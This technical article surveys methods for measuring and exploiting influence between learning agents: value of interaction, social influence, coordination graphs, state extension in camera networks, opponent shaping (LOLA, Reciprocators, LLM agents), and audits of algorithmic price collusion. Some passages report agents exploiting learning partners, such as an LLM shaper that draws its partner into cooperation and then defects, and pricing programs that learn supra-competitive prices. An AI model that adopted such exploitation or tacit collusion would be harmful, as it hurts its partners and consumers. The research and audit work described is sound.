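The probability in the denominator depends on agent 1's state and action, while the probability in the numerator averages over them. V is the long-term value of the new state to agent 2. The full formula also multiplies this part by the discount factor, which the next example leaves out.

Suppose a door opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch, which it does half the time, and being on the other side is worth 10 to agent 2. When agent 1 is on the switch, agent 2 gets through with probability 1, compared with 0.5 on average. This part is then (1 − 0.5 / 1) × 10 = 5, so agent 1 receives a bonus for standing on the switch, even if neither agent earns an ordinary reward until much later.

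The part for immediate rewards is less suitable for detecting influence. If A always pushes the box and B chooses at random, A's reward is 0.5 above its average when B pushes and 0.5 below when B pulls. These differences cancel out, as differences from an average always do. The other part is also zero because the box has only one state, so the value of interaction is 0. Yet Wang and colleagues state that this happens only when neither agent affects the other's rewards or transitions. The cancellation is harmless if the goal is to reward an agent for particular steps, because the +0.5 steps are the ones to encourage. But an agent that used the average to decide whether a neighbour matters would miss the influence.

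*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) avoids this cancellation by squaring the differences before adding them up. Each difference is an estimate of how another agent's action values would change if one agent kept returning to a particular observation and action. The method needs a shared record of all the agents' experiences.

Wang and colleagues' method also requires access that separate owners are unlikely to grant. During training, every agent can use the states, actions, rewards and value functions of all the others, and it has to learn the transition probabilities. After training, each agent needs only its own state.

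One experiment shows why it matters whether an influence affects rewards. In a maze with four rooms, two agents earned a reward only if both reached the upper right room. One agent could affect the other's movements through six combinations of switch and door, but only two helped the agents reach that room. Wang and colleagues compared the value of interaction with a simpler measure, the mutual information between one agent's state and action and the other's next state. After 7,400 training updates, mutual information still gave three doors equal importance, while the value of interaction clearly distinguished the two useful combinations from the rest.

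### Influence on actions and on physical objects

One agent can also influence what another does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by asking how agent j would have acted if agent k had done something else. They compare the probabilities of agent j's actions, given what agent k really did, with the average of those probabilities over agent k's possible actions:

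c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) × log₂( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s) )

Suppose camera 1 chooses between doors A and B at random, and camera 2 then picks the same door 90% of the time. Camera 2 therefore picks each door half the time overall. The influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits. Averaged over many steps, this measure equals the mutual information between the two cameras' actions, so it also falls to zero if camera 1 settles on one door.

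To calculate its influence on agent j, agent k needs either agent j's policy or a model that predicts agent j's actions. Jaques and colleagues tried both with groups of five agents that received an additional reward for influencing others. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, ordinary learners collected 89 points in total. Agents rewarded for influence collected 190 when they had direct access to the others' policies and 392 when they learned a model. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast, ordinary learners collected 485, agents with access to policies 1,073, and agents that learned a model 588. In a related experiment where agents sent each other messages, an agent's influence was above its average in less than 10% of steps, so a short test could easily miss most of it.

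Influence on actions differs from influence on rewards. If A always pushes the box, nothing B does changes A's action, so the measure of influence on actions is 0 although A's reward depends entirely on B. Conversely, camera 1 might make camera 2 turn without affecting what camera 2 earns. Jaques and colleagues also concede that an agent might influence another in a way that isn't cooperative.

Seitzer and colleagues measure a robot's influence on an object as the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next state. To calculate this, they train a neural network to predict the object's next position, then compare its predictions for 64 randomly chosen actions. The robot has some influence at that moment if the predictions differ, and none if they are all about the same. Because the actions are random, the measure doesn't necessarily fall when the robot settles into a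 routine, but the network must have learned from data in which the robot tried such actions.

In the pick-and-place test, its ranking accuracy was 97%, compared with 84% for a simpler measure of uncertainty about the object's next position and 79% for a signal of whether the robot was touching the object. The contact signal did worse because a robot can have influence before it touches anything. If the object is within reach, the robot's choice of action determines whether the object moves.

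Their method needs a full view of the state, already divided into objects, and they tested it with only one robot. They leave influence between other entities for future work. For two agents, one could treat an agent's reward as the object. The measure would then be 1 bit for the box when A always pushes.

| Measure | What the agent needs to know | B's influence when A always pushes and B chooses at random |
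|---|---|---|
| Total impact | The state, all actions and its own rewards | 1 |
| Value of interaction | All agents' states, actions and value functions, and a transition model | 0 |
| Influence on actions | The other agent's policy, or a model of it | 0 |
| Influence on objects | The full state, divided into objects, and a transition model | 1 bit, with A's reward as the object |

*Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) presents a more recent method that measures an agent's influence on each part of the state separately. A walking robot, for example, changes its own position but has little effect on the positions of other robots. For each part of the state, the method measures the mutual information between an agent's action and the change in that part, given the other agents' actions. The parts for which this value exceeds a threshold make up the action's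 influence scope, which the team uses to work out which agents deserve credit for a result. Unlike the measure of Seitzer and colleagues, this one averages over a wide range of situations. A designer still has to decide how much influence is enough when choosing the threshold.

### Finding the states in which coordination matters

Agents often need to consider each other only in certain states. Two warehouse robots, for example, can ignore each other until they approach the same doorway. The state impact gives each state a number, while a coordination graph, described by Guestrin and colleagues in 2002, is simpler. It has a node for each agent and an edge between two agents whose actions matter to each other, and the edges can differ from state to state.

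The graph can save a lot of memory. For three cameras with 27 actions each, a table of all the combinations has 27³ = 19,683 entries per state. If cameras 1 and 2 influence each other and camera 3 is independent, two smaller tables with 27² + 27 = 756 entries in total are enough. But Pieroth and colleagues point out that strict independence is rare. If even a tiny influence counts, the graph may connect every agent. Good approximations can often leave out the weak links.

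Someone also has to decide where to put the edges between agents. In *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, Kok and Vlassis started with agents that coordinate only in states chosen in advance. In *Utile coordination*, Kok, 't Hoen and colleagues (2005) let the agents find these states themselves. The agents start as uncoordinated learners and keep statistics on their expected long-term rewards. They add an edge when the statistics show a significant difference.

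For example, suppose a robot at a doorway records its return 50 times with another robot nearby and 50 times without. The averages are 6 and 8, and the standard deviation is 3 in both cases. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2 / 50) = 0.6, so the difference of 2 is 3.3 standard errors. If the other robot had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about one in a thousand tests. The robot would have good reason to take the other one into account at the doorway.

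In 2010, De Hauwere and colleagues developed a related method called coordinating Q-learning. According to *Transfer Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, it uses statistical tests to decide whether an agent should add information about other agents to its state. The same paper describes a 2009 alternative by Melo and Veloso, which gives the agent an extra action that makes this information available. The agent can then learn from its rewards when that action is worthwhile.

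Tests for such conflicts used only immediate rewards. De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé (2011) set out to remove this restriction in *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS*. In the charger example, robot A would detect a loss only while it was standing still with an empty battery, when it could no longer do anything about it. In the earlier step, when the robots could still agree on who needed the charger, its immediate reward was higher than usual. A test on returns would detect the loss in that earlier step.

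Testing every state separately requires much more data than testing a neighbour once. A camera that divides its time equally among 72 states gets about 139 samples per state from 10,000 steps. To detect a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 780 independent samples per state, or at least 56,000 steps. With five neighbours, it would run 360 tests, which requires a stricter threshold and therefore more samples.

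Utile coordination is designed for cooperative agents that all begin as learners, so it does not meet Rudolph and colleagues' requirement that a method should work for machines that have different owners or never adapt. An agent could run a test on its own returns without help, but to identify which neighbour was influencing them, it would still need to know what each neighbour was doing at the time.

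## Changing what the agent learns once an influence is found

A camera that finds that its neighbour's pan angle affects its reward can use this knowledge only if its learning method takes the angle into account. Rudolph and colleagues add the neighbour's setting to the camera's state. The camera then learns a separate value for each action at each of the neighbour's angles, so nobody has to specify whether it should look where the neighbour looks or somewhere else. This also works if the neighbour never adapts.

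### Adding the neighbour's setting to the state

If the neighbour's setting can take k values, each old state s becomes k new states, s₁ to sₖ. The camera keeps what it has learned by copying every old action value into all k of them:

Q(sᵢ, a) = Q(s, a) for i = 1, …, k

In the door example, if camera 2 chooses at random, camera 1 learns a value of 0.5 for both doors. After the extension, camera 1 has four values, one for each door when camera 2 is at door A and one for each door when camera 2 is at door B. All four start at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten tries of door A while camera 2 is also there raise door A's value for that case to 0.83, and ten tries of door A while camera 2 is at door B lower its value for that case to 0.17.

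Copying saves the most work when the neighbour matters only in some states. If a wall hides half of camera 1's area from its neighbour, the copied values for that half are already correct, and camera 1 only has to relearn the rest. But each entry in a larger table gets fewer updates. Adding a neighbour's 12 pan angles turns the cut-down camera's 1,944 entries into 23,328, so learning each one takes about 12 times as long if the neighbour uses all its angles equally often.

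If a detection later proves false, the camera merges the new states by averaging their values:

Q(s, a) = (1 / k) × Σ Q(sᵢ, a)

Rudolph and colleagues describe this step as averaging, but their printed formula omits the division by k. That formula would merge 12 entries of about 2 into a value of 24. Any action the camera tried next would then bring less reward than estimated, and the camera would try all the others before its estimates recovered.

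To limit false detections, each camera adds only the highest-ranked setting after each round of measurement, and only if that setting beats the notional agent by the required factor. A table can't hold a continuous state, such as an exact position, so for these cases Rudolph and colleagues suggest a classifier system, which learns rules that each cover a range of states.

### Which agent decides first

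A delayed influence causes no difficulty, because the agent already knows the neighbour's setting when it has to act. With an immediate influence, the agent must wait for the neighbour to decide, then read its choice from a message or a sensor. The neighbour may itself be waiting for a third agent. In a row of six cameras that each follow the one before, the last must wait for five decisions in every step.

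If cameras 1 and 2 each wait for the other, neither will ever move. Before adding a setting, Rudolph and colleagues therefore check that it would not create a loop of agents waiting for each other. As a result, only one camera in any pair can respond to the other, even if each influences the other.

When both agents want the same thing, it is enough for one to respond to the other. If camera 1 chooses a door and camera 2 follows, both earn 1 every time. But if an intruder replaces camera 2 and wants to be at the other door, whoever moves second wins every round. Neither competitor would agree to go first, and Rudolph and colleagues give no rule for choosing the order.

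An agent can avoid waiting by using the neighbour's previous setting instead, unless the neighbour can jump to any setting in one step.

### Adding only the settings that matter

Without detection, a camera could simply add every setting of every neighbour to its state. The number of states shows why this soon becomes impossible:

| What camera 1 adds to its own 72 states | Number of states |
|---|---|
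| Nothing | 72 |
| One neighbour's pan | 864 |
| One neighbour's pan, tilt and zoom | 5,184 |
| All settings of two neighbours | 373,248 |
| All settings of five neighbours | 139,314,069,504 |

Rudolph and colleagues ran their learning experiments for 500,000 steps. With 5,184 states, each state would be visited 96 times on average. With 139 billion states, a camera that never visited the same state twice would reach only about one in 280,000. Methods such as coordinating Q-learning, which add information about other agents only in selected states, could reduce the table further.

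### Rewards in the camera networks

In their 2016 experiment, Rudolph and colleagues compared state extension with distributed W-learning, an existing method for learning in groups. In ordinary W-learning, an agent has one Q-learner for each goal, and each learner proposes an action. Each learner also keeps a W-value, an estimate of how much it would lose if the agent carried out another learner's proposal. The agent follows the learner with the highest W-value. The distributed version adds learners that use the neighbours' states and rewards, so the agent also takes its neighbours' interests into account. A cooperation coefficient sets how much weight those interests get.

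The network had three cameras, two of which could see the same area. Rudolph and colleagues measured the influences beforehand. The neighbour's pan ranked highest, followed by its tilt, and its zoom had hardly any effect. They then ran each version 20 times for 500,000 steps:

| Method | Approximate reward at the end |
|---|---|
| No cooperation | 83 |
| Distributed W-learning with the best coefficient (0.2) | 96 |
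| State extended by the neighbour's tilt only | 90 |
| State extended by the neighbour's pan | 225 |

With a cooperation coefficient of 0.4 or more, distributed W-learning did no better than cameras that did not cooperate. It probably did poorly because one learner's state includes the camera's own position and another's includes the neighbour's, but no learner has a value for a combination of the two.

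The comparison between pan and tilt is the most informative part of this experiment. Both versions add a setting of the same neighbour, so the difference in results comes from the choice of setting, and the measured ranking had correctly picked pan. A few runs with tilt or zoom alone found a nearly optimal strategy, but most did not. Adding tilt and zoom to pan slowed learning between about 150,000 and 300,000 steps and sped up the small improvements after that.

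In the second camera scenario, where objects pass on every side of cameras 1 and 2, Rudolph and colleagues gave camera 1 all three of camera 2's settings from the start. The reward reached about 25 after 250,000 steps, which they describe as optimal, while independent learners never got above 16. Cameras that had to detect the influence first reached a similar level but took longer. Copying the old values did not help these cameras because the neighbour matters in every state in this layout.

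A third scenario had six cameras and several pillars that blocked their views. Only five pairs of cameras could see a common area: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 5 and 6. Over ten runs, independent learners received an average reward of about 2. Rudolph and colleagues explain that these learners got stuck once they explored less, because each had come to prefer a single setting whatever its neighbours did. Cameras that detected influences and extended their states received more than 3. They did equally well whether they based each detection on the last 3,000 samples or the last 10,000.

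In one example run, the cameras had formed five links after 200,000 steps, which matched the five pairs. According to Rudolph, two links included pan, tilt and zoom, two included pan and tilt, and one included only pan. These pairs could not have formed more than five links, because the rule against loops allows only one direction per pair.

These gains are large, but the evidence is narrow. All the experiments were simulations with at most 20 runs per setting. In the six-camera scenario, a camera could jump to any setting in one step and its discount factor was 0, so that test involved no planning ahead. The only other multi-agent method tested was distributed W-learning, from 2010. Nobody compared state extension with a modern method such as multi-agent PPO, so the published results don't show whether it would still perform better.

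Rudolph also kept the influences the same throughout each run. In practice, they might change, for example if a camera breaks and can no longer turn towards the shared area. Rudolph recommends repeating the detection on a sliding window of recent samples, starting with a short window and lengthening it if the agent finds no influence. Results were equally good with 3,000 and 10,000 samples, which suggests that a short window can be enough, but the influences did not change during those runs.

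### What an agent has to remember about others

An extended state includes the neighbour's current setting, but an agent that plans ahead also needs to predict what the neighbour will do later. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, worked out how much the agent needs to know to make this prediction. In their introductory example, a waiter needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it.

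In a second example, two robots search a house for a lost object. Each is penalized for moving and for every step until one of them finds the object. Robot 2's route matters to robot 1 only through the chance that robot 2 finds the object in the next step. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and robot 2 is about to make its first search, in room 3. The chance that it finds the object there is 1 in 4 if robot 1 has not searched any rooms yet, but 1 in 2 if robot 1 has already searched rooms 1 and 2 without finding it. Robot 1 therefore has to remember which rooms it has searched itself.

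This approach is called influence-based abstraction. It divides the world into the agent's local state x, the few outside variables u that affect x directly, and everything else. The agent predicts its next local state x′ with

P(x′ | l, a) = Σ T(x′ | x, u, a) × I(u | l)

The sum runs over the possible values of u, and l is the agent's own history of local states and actions. T describes how the local state changes, and I gives the probability of each value of u given that history. In the house, u is whether the other robot finds the object, and I is the probability of that, either 1 in 4 or 1 in 2.

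Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent with this smaller model can do as well as one with a model of the whole environment. However, calculating I requires knowing the environment's rules and the other agents' policies, and those policies must stay fixed. Calculating I exactly is also far too slow in most realistic problems.

Suau and colleagues instead used neural networks to estimate I in their agents' separate simulators. The agents first act together in a simulator of the whole system, which produces examples of local histories and outside influences for the networks to learn from. The agents then train in parallel and return to the full simulator from time to time to collect new examples.

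Suau and colleagues tested the method with up to 100 traffic lights and up to 100 warehouse robots. Each traffic light predicted whether a car would enter from each of its four incoming lanes. Each robot collected items from shelves it shared with neighbours it could not see, and predicted where those neighbours were. For the robots, they used a network that carries memory from step to step.

Training 100 traffic lights for 4 million steps took less than 6 hours, compared with more than 10 days in the full simulator. The agents also learned better policies, while those in the full simulator often got stuck in poor ones. The agents did badly when the prediction networks were left untrained, so the influences mattered and could not simply be ignored to save time.

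How often the predictions need updating depends on the task. With 25 traffic lights, retraining the networks at least once every million steps was important. With 25 warehouse robots, training them once at the beginning was enough, and retraining every 100,000 steps made the agents worse. Suau and colleagues suggest that frequent updates make agents adapt to poor policies that their neighbours will soon abandon.

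The method needs a simulator of the whole system and a designer who knows which outside variables directly affect each agent. A traffic light operator can supply both. Where these are missing, adding the observed settings to the state is more practical.

### When the partner learns from what the agent does

State extension helps an agent respond to what its partner is doing, but not influence what the partner will learn to do. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. In a common version, two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

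In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary learners on this game. Each learner's state included both players' last moves, so it already contained the partner's setting. The learners still ended up defecting and got about −2 per round.

A simpler game shows why. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Agent 2 does agent 1 a favour with probability θ₂, and agent 1 returns each favour with probability θ₁. Their average rewards are

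V₁ = 3θ₂ − θ₁θ₂

V₂ = 3θ₁θ₂ − θ₂

Both probabilities start at 0.5. Returning favours only lowers agent 1's reward, so an ordinary learner does it less and less. Agent 2 gains from doing favours only while θ₁ is above one third. Once θ₁ falls below that, agent 2 does fewer favours and eventually stops. Both agents then earn nothing, although they would earn 2 each if agent 2 always did favours and agent 1 always returned them.

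Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, lets agent 1 take this reaction into account. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take one ordinary learning step, and improves the reward it will get after that step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ]

Here δ is agent 1's step size and η is agent 2's. The first term in the brackets is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns. In real applications θ₁ and θ₂ are long lists of numbers, but the principle is the same.

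In the favour game, the first term is −0.5 at the start. With η = 0.2, the second term is 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 1.5. The total is +1, so agent 1 returns more favours, and agent 2 keeps learning to do favours. With this η, the total stays positive for all values of θ₁ and θ₂, so both probabilities rise to 1.

The second term is zero if agent 2 does not influence agent 1's reward, or if agent 1 does not influence what agent 2 learns. An agent can therefore use influence detection to decide which partners are worth this extra effort. It can use the change-and-change-back test to check whether any of them responds at all.

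In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat. But LOLA needs the partner's policy parameters, or at least an estimate of them. Foerster, Chen and colleagues write in *Learning to model other minds* that the method also needs a lot of memory and computation, and can become unstable when an agent has to estimate its partner's policy.

The assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner is also wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempts to fix LOLA, including COLA and a version that mixes LOLA with a more stable rule.

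### Returning help and harm

An agent can also shape its partner without knowing how the partner learns. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give an agent an extra reward for returning the help or harm it receives. This agent, which they call a Reciprocator, measures the influence of each action with a one-step version of the value of interaction.

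The Reciprocator keeps a running balance B of what its partner has done for it, minus what it has done for its partner:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + partner's influence on Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on partner

Its extra reward in each step is

R(t) = B(t − 1) × Reciprocator's influence on partner

If the balance is 2 and the Reciprocator's next action raises the partner's expected reward by 0.5, the Reciprocator receives an extra reward of 1. If the balance is −2, it receives the same extra reward for lowering the partner's expected reward by 0.5. Both actions bring the balance closer to zero. The partner needs no special method, because it finds that it does better by helping the Reciprocator than by harming it.

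Zhou and colleagues tested several kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above. M-FOS, the last in the table, learns how to shape partners by watching many complete training runs:

| Learner | Reward against its own kind | Reward against an ordinary learner | Ordinary learner's reward against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.09 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
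| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −0.65 | −1.88 |

M-FOS gets the most reward against ordinary learners by exploiting them. The Reciprocator gets less reward but brings its partner close to full cooperation.

In a harder game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. Two Reciprocators earned a reward of about 8 per 32 steps, while Foerster and colleagues had reported about 2 for LOLA agents that estimated each other's policies. Zhou and colleagues concede that giving both agents an extra reward arguably turns the dilemma into a cooperative game, so the results against ordinary learners are better evidence that a Reciprocator can change a selfish partner's behaviour.

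In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the partner became predictable, its actions matched its average behaviour, so the partner's measured influence dropped to zero. The extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the partner until the partner started defecting again. The method also assumes that every agent can see the full state and everyone's actions and rewards.

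### Language-model agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can shape another's learning, using two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One was an ordinary learner that updated itself after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated itself only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for how its actions affected what its partner learned. The shaper could not see its partner's parameters. It received only the last moves and a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred.

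In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 each per round by always defecting. The shaper earned 3.96 and its partner only 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then just enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then gradually stopped. An otherwise ordinary learner that was given a summary of the current episode's moves could not shape its partner this way, so more information in the state was not enough. The shaper also had to learn from rewards that covered several of its partner's updates.

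The same method can help both players. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96.

Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model, which chose between two fixed words in simple two-action games. A shaper that could negotiate in ordinary language might do better or worse. The exploitation also depends on a partner that keeps training on its interactions, so this form of it would not work on a model with fixed parameters.

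A model with fixed parameters can still adapt to a partner within a single conversation or game by using the record of play so far. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence-model agents of this kind against a wide variety of partners. The agents learned to work out a good response to each partner during the game, and to cooperate. They needed varied partners in training but, unlike LOLA, no built-in assumption about how their partners learn.

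## Checking for influence among agents already in use

A regulator may suspect that two companies' pricing programs affect each other. As an outside auditor, it can observe the programs, wait for an event that changes one of them, or run an experiment by changing something around them. It cannot rewrite either program, add settings to its state or make it explore more.

### What each kind of audit can prove

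Observation is the easiest option, and it requires no permission where prices are public. Suppose two petrol stations' prices rise and fall together. A measure such as transfer entropy can show that one station's price helps to predict the other's next price, but both stations may be following the cost of oil or an unrecorded shared cause. Observation can show which agents to examine more closely, but it can seldom prove that one affects another.

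A natural change can provide stronger evidence. Suppose one station closes for a month of repairs, and its neighbour's margin (retail price minus wholesale cost) rises from 8 to 10 cents a litre, while margins at similar stations elsewhere rise from 8 to 9 cents. The closure caused the neighbour's extra 1 cent increase, provided that both margins would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *Selling Gasoline as a By-Product* (Haucap, Heimeshoff and Siekmann, 2016) uses a recurring change of this kind in Germany. Some stations that sell petrol as a sideline have restricted opening hours, so the number of local competitors varies for reasons unrelated to the day's prices.

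A new competitor's arrival is usually weaker evidence than a closure for repairs, because companies choose where to open. If they prefer places where margins are already rising, the auditor may mistake that trend for an effect of the arrival.

An experiment can show an effect without these assumptions. Even without access to the agents' code, an auditor may be able to change what an agent sees, add a participant to the market, or run copies of the agents in a test environment. If the auditor makes the changes at random, permutation and interference tests can show whether the agents' later behaviour differs by more than chance would explain. The result holds only for the conditions tested. For example, a fresh copy of a pricing program may behave differently from one that has spent a year learning from real customers.

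### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Pricing programs can affect each other even if neither has any information about the other. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each experiment with prices as if they had no competitor. In every round, a seller sells

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

There are no production costs. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, is 0.40. A single owner of both businesses would charge 0.80. At these two prices, a seller's profits are:

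| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

Whatever the rival does, 0.40 earns more. A seller that experimented while its rival's price stayed fixed would soon discover this. But Hansen and colleagues' sellers both use an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each price a score:

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

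Here t is the number of the current round and n is the number of times the seller has tried the price. The second term favours prices the seller has rarely tried. The seller always charges the price with the highest score, and the algorithm uses randomness only to break ties.

If demand has no random element, the sellers can reach the high price as follows:

1. Each seller tries both prices once. Suppose both happen to start with 0.80 and then try 0.40. Each records a profit of 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one.
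2. The two sellers now have identical records, so they choose the same price in round 3 and in every later round.
3. Neither ever undercuts the other, so neither discovers that undercutting would earn 0.240.
4. The high price appears to be better. Both sellers go back to the low price only to check it, and they do so less and less often.

If the sellers start with opposite prices, each records 0.240 for the low price and 0 for the high one. Because their records are still identical, they choose the same price as each other from round 3 onwards, and profits from matching prices gradually outweigh the first two results. Hansen and colleagues prove that in both cases the share of rounds at the low price falls towards zero.

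The sellers misjudge demand because their price experiments are correlated. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explain this in their online appendix with sellers that fit a straight line to their past sales. When a seller raises its price by 0.10, its sales fall by 0.09. If its rival makes the same increase at the same time, the seller gains back 0.06, so its sales fall by only 0.03. It concludes that its customers are a third as sensitive to price as they really are, and the best price for such customers is 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.80. If the two prices had varied independently, both sellers would have estimated the sensitivity correctly and settled at 0.40.

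Like other independent learners, each seller averages over its rival's behaviour, but here the average for each price comes almost entirely from rounds in which the rival charged the same price.

Random changes in demand can break this pattern. They give the sellers different records, so the sellers try prices at different times and find out that undercutting pays. Hansen and colleagues ran 500 simulations with 91 possible prices for 2 million rounds each, and varied the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

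| Signal relative to noise | Median price | Simulations with the two prices less than a cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

Sellers that instead chose a random price in 1% of rounds settled at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level, so a little independent exploration kept prices competitive in these simulations.

The influence is also hard for an auditor to detect. When sellers always charge the same price, conditioning cannot separate the effects of their prices, and the same is true of any two agents whose actions always change together. The auditor would have to make one of the sellers vary its price independently.

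Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the prices of 830 products on Amazon. For many products, the correlation between the two top sellers' prices was close to 0 or close to 1. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new customer reviews, the two sellers' prices tended to be more strongly correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. These results fit the simulations but don't confirm the mechanism, because the researchers could not observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or actual demand. A shared supplier could also make two sellers' prices move together.

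Later theoretical results show that whether prices rise depends largely on how the sellers learn. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions in which a much simpler method also leads to high prices. The sellers set random prices for an initial period, estimate demand without considering their rivals, and then charge the price that looks best. The same paper contrasts this with two other models from 2026, in which prices rose only if the sellers' experiments were correlated or they imitated each other's prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites a result in which sellers that ignore their rivals converge to the competitive price. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a program's prices will be competitive just from knowing that it ignores its rivals.

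### Sellers that respond to their rivals

The Q-learning sellers in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) do take account of their rivals, since their state includes the prices that all sellers recently charged. Without being told to collude or exchanging messages, they learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below the monopoly level. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily lowering its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

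Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion. They cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning sellers with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than others did. Such sellers cannot punish rivals, so they had probably just failed to learn the best strategy.

An auditor with copies of the programs could test for punishment by forcing one copy to cut its price for a single round. Calvano and colleagues' sellers would respond to the cut itself. One of Hansen and colleagues' sellers would receive no data about the cut except the drop in its own profit, from 0.192 to 0 in the two-price example. It might eventually lower its price too, but only because its average profit at the high price had fallen. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, suggest that regulators could run such tests in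 simulated markets before companies use the programs.

The simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would take about 23 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. But the study's simulations don't show how quickly prices would rise in a real market.

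Another possible test uses the results of a single seller. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more it would have earned by always charging some other price instead. This extra profit is called swap regret. In the two-price example, a seller that always charges 0.80 alongside its rival earns 0.192 per round but could have earned 0.240 at 0.40, so its regret is 0.048. If both charge 0.40, neither has any regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a proposal to treat sellers as competitive if their swap regret shrinks towards zero. Sellers that fail the test may be making statistical mistakes or using strategies that reward and punish their rivals.

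To apply the test, a regulator needs to know the seller's costs. Suppose the regulator can't rule out a cost of 0.14 per unit. At that cost, the seller would earn (0.80 − 0.14) × 0.24 = 0.158 by charging 0.80, and only (0.40 − 0.14) × 0.60 = 0.156 by undercutting at 0.40. If these were the only two prices available, the seller could claim that it had no regret. In experiments with a version of this test, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level. The test also doesn't identify which rival, if any, influenced the seller.

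### German petrol stations

Real markets are harder to study than simulated ones because companies seldom reveal what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations have to report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed price records. However, they had no list of the stations that had adopted the software.

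Clark and Ershov write that their team inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week with the strongest evidence of a sudden change. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they classified the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the sudden changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

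Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a well-run station might adopt the software early and also raise its margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, as a sign of support from headquarters.

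Suppose support from headquarters raises the share of stations that adopt from 10% to 50%, and the average margin across all stations by 0.5 cents a litre. If the support affects margins only through adoption, the extra 40% of stations account for the whole increase. Adoption then raises the margin at those stations by an average of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 cents a litre.

Clark and Ershov report that adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors, whereas software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov report that margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a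 competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase.

The effect of one station's software depended on what its neighbours used, which is good evidence that the stations' pricing influenced one another. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, a delay one would expect if the programs had to learn.

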